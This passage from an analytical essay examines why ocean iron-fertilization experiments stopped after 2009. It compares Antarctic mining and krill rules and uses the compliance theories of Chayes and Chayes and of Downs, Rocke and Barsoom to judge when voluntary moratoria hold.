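| June 2007–March 2009 | First London statements, Bonn decision, London resolution | 1 | 1.8 |
| April 2009–November 2026 | The same, plus the 2010 framework and the 2013 amendment (not in force) | 0 | 17.7 |

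The experiments stopped 29 months before any treaty meeting objected. That gap could be chance. If experiments happened independently at an average rate of one a year, there would be about a 9% chance of none in 29 months, and a higher chance if funding came in bursts. But chance cannot plausibly explain nearly 18 years without an experiment.

The first gap also has a scientific reason. According to Buesseler and colleagues, the early experiments tested whether adding iron makes algae grow in iron-poor water, and it consistently did. By 2005 an oceanographer who wanted money for another voyage needed a new question. The obvious one was how much carbon stays in the deep sea, but answering it would require fertilizing a larger patch and monitoring it for months rather than weeks.

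Disappointing results probably also mattered. Yoon and colleagues find that only one of the 13 experiments, EIFEX, significantly increased the carbon sinking out of the surface layer. Buesseler counted two that showed carbon reaching the deep sea, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Complicated Role of Iron in Ocean Health and Climate Change*. Buesseler and colleagues report that at least five showed carbon leaving the upper ocean, but that only one had adequate instruments for measuring what happened further down. The counts differ because they use different depths and standards of proof. In most of the experiments, scientists had not measured enough to tell whether the method failed.

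LOHAFEX was more clearly discouraging. Discover's *Iron-Dumping Experiment Is a Bust* reported that its co-chief scientist, Victor Smetacek, thought the amount of carbon it removed was almost negligible. But in 2012 Smetacek's team published much better results from EIFEX, which Scientific American covered as an answer to whether such blooms store much carbon. No new experiment followed. If poor results had been the main obstacle, this success should have revived some interest, although one good result in 13 is weak justification for an expensive voyage.

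Estimates of how much carbon dioxide iron fertilization could remove had also fallen. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* puts the maximum by 2100 at probably less than 400 billion tonnes, or about 11 years of current emissions. It cites this limit, the side effects and the legal restrictions as reasons to doubt that anyone will use fertilization on a large scale, but does not try to separate their effects.

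Scientists who wanted to continue mostly blame politics. Buesseler told Smithsonian magazine that the 2008 moratorium "put the kibosh" on experiments, and told Mongabay in 2023 that the gap was largely due to pressure from interest groups and bad behaviour by Planktos and other companies. The two accounts are compatible, because campaigners used the moratorium as an argument against experiments. But Buesseler was trying to revive the research, and Yoon and colleagues were designing a Korean experiment, so they all had a reason to emphasise obstacles other than poor results.

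The law was less of an obstacle than these accounts suggest. The London Parties had exempted legitimate research, and *Potential use of engineered nanoparticles in ocean fertilization* describes small experiments as still possible. No research team is publicly known to have been refused permission for an iron experiment under the 2010 framework. Scientists and their funders seem to have feared a long public argument more than a refusal. In 2023 NOAA gave Buesseler's colleagues $2 million for iron research, but only for computer modelling, which is a normal first step and also avoids any accusation of dumping.

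The long gap after 2009 therefore looks mostly like a side effect on legitimate science, which weak results made easier to accept. It doesn't show that the London resolution worked, because the London Parties never asked scientists to stop. The Bonn decision did call on governments to prevent experiments in the open ocean, and by that standard they complied almost completely. The count is also weak evidence about companies, whose plans originally prompted both decisions. The only large commercial release was in 2012, four years after governments had agreed that such releases should not happen.

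### A default that one state can defend

If defaults matter, rules without an end date should survive disagreement and rules that need renewal should lapse, whatever their merits. The two krill rules are close to a controlled comparison. They covered the same fishery, and the same governments were arguing about them in 2024, but only the rule without an end date survived.

The mining ban has the same advantage as the overall krill limit, and some scientists think it extends to fertilization. *Ocean acidification in a geoengineering context* argues that geoengineering south of 60° South would require an amendment to the Madrid Protocol, which any single Consultative Party could now block. This probably overstates the legal obstacle. The Protocol does not mention fertilization, and scientists fertilized a patch at about 66° South in 2002, when the Protocol was already in force. A large project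 would have to pass the Protocol's environmental assessment but would not face an express ban like the one on mining.

Even so, the region's politics affect where scientists plan to work. Buesseler and colleagues (2024) think the Southern Ocean has the greatest potential for removing carbon but also the "greatest political constraints". They chose the north-east Pacific for their first trials, partly because it is easier to reach and its waters are calmer.

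A default keeps a rule in place but does not make anyone follow it. No single government can repeal the biodiversity convention's call for restraint, but that did not stop Make Sunsets from launching in Nevada. The krill limit worked because governments closed the fishery when the fleet's catch reached the limit. Few people tried any of these activities, probably mainly because there was little to gain, and national governments had the most influence over those who did. The default mattered most where governments were already willing to apply the rule.

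### Compliance without enforcement

Political scientists have long disagreed about why states keep agreements that nobody enforces. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then follow the rules by habit because reconsidering every commitment would take too much time. When states fall short, the cause is often vague wording or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes look for other ways to improve compliance than sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

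They concede that nobody can prove this general tendency with statistics. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions against the borders it respected. The 28 years without a mine in Antarctica since the ban took effect are just as hard to weigh as evidence, because most governments did not want to open one.

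Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about how officials behave. They argue that opponents of a rule within a government seldom propose to break it and instead dispute what it means. Germany's Research Ministry did this when it apparently accepted that LOHAFEX met the condition about coastal waters. Russia likewise calls its Antarctic surveys science rather than rejecting the mining ban. Vague wording can lead to innocent mistakes, but it can also give a government an excuse for something it had already decided to do.

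Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that states promised very little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite rehearsing less, because it has switched to easier music. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it.

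Their model shows why deep agreements need enforcement. Suppose two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each does best if it cheats while the other keeps its promise, and as the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. To prevent cheating, the threatened punishment must outweigh that gain. In their example, a 5% cut holds if cheating is punished by two periods of renewed high tariffs. A cut of about 37% holds only if the punishment lasts for ever, and no threat of this kind can sustain a larger cut.

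Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in real treaties. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed both countries to increase their weapons by 50–70%, roughly as they had planned. Most cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which restricts them. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened penalties when they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

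This criticism fits the mining ban and the geoengineering decision. In 1991 no company was about to mine in Antarctica, and in 2010 no government was preparing to cool the planet, so almost nobody had to change plans. It also fits the failure to create new Antarctic reserves, which would have required fishing states to give up good fishing grounds.

The krill limit is a harder case because it began to restrict fishing only in 2025, when the fleet first reached it, and companies still obeyed it. Downs and colleagues could fairly reply that this agreement had some enforcement behind it. Only about a dozen ships fish for krill, they report their catches during the season, and a captain who ignored the closure could lose the licence to fish. But the threat of losing a licence came from national governments, because the commission cannot punish anyone.

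Governments can therefore benefit from adopting a shallow rule early, when it is easy to agree on because it requires them to give up nothing. The rule may then already be in place when the activity becomes attractive. The mining ban could work the same way if Antarctic oil became profitable, but the gain from cheating might be far greater than for krill. In the model of Downs and colleagues, the ban would then fail unless other governments were prepared to punish cheating severely, for example by refusing to buy the oil.

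Obeying a rule also does not necessarily solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling treaty kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that whale populations crashed. The krill fleet has kept almost exactly to its overall limit while catching more krill near penguin colonies than before.

For ocean fertilization, the "depth" of restraint differed between scientists and governments. Oceanographers went from one experiment a year to none, a larger change than any government or mining company had to make. The governments that funded them gave up very little, since cancelling a voyage saves money. This may be why restraint on research held so well without any formal penalty.

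### When these cases are useful precedents

For restraint to hold, other governments have to be able to detect a breach. They would notice a mine in Antarctica, or a fleet of aircraft spraying particles for years. Iron released at sea is harder to detect, as the Haida case showed. Satellites recorded a large bloom near the site on 25 August 2012, but The Conversation pointed out that the water already contained plenty of algae on 8 August. Using the tracks of drifting buoys, it estimated that the crew began spreading iron about 15 August, although other accounts put the release in July. In a 2002 experiment nearby, algae took about 14 days to become as dense as they were on 25 August. On this evidence, the iron had at most strengthened a natural bloom, and a satellite image alone would not have proved that there had been a release.

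The number of capable actors matters even more. If each actor has an independent 2% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five governments but 98% with 200 companies. Only a few states could cool the planet or mine in Antarctica against the wishes of others, but almost anyone can launch a weather balloon for geoengineering, as someone already has.

An agreement also has to come before people have much to gain from the technology. The biodiversity convention's Parties acted in time on geoengineering but were too late to agree on a moratorium for gene drives. The precedents are therefore most relevant while a technology is still far from use, which is when governments find it hardest to define what they are restricting.

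Finally, restraint can hold only if the activity can still be stopped after someone has started. Canadian officers searched the Haida corporation's office about eight months after the release. The delay did little damage because a bloom fades within weeks or months, and the company needed another ship and more money to repeat the release. An Antarctic mine would take years to build, giving other governments time to object. Solar geoengineering is easy to stop in its first year, but after decades a sudden halt could cause rapid warming. An organism with a gene drive might spread irreversibly after a single release.

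This last condition is the hardest to meet, because all of these moratoria had breaches or disputed cases. Governments could respond slowly to the Haida release and the Make Sunsets balloons without serious consequences because both were too small to do lasting harm on a large scale. If one release of a different technology could do such harm, the same record of occasional breaches and late responses would count as failure.
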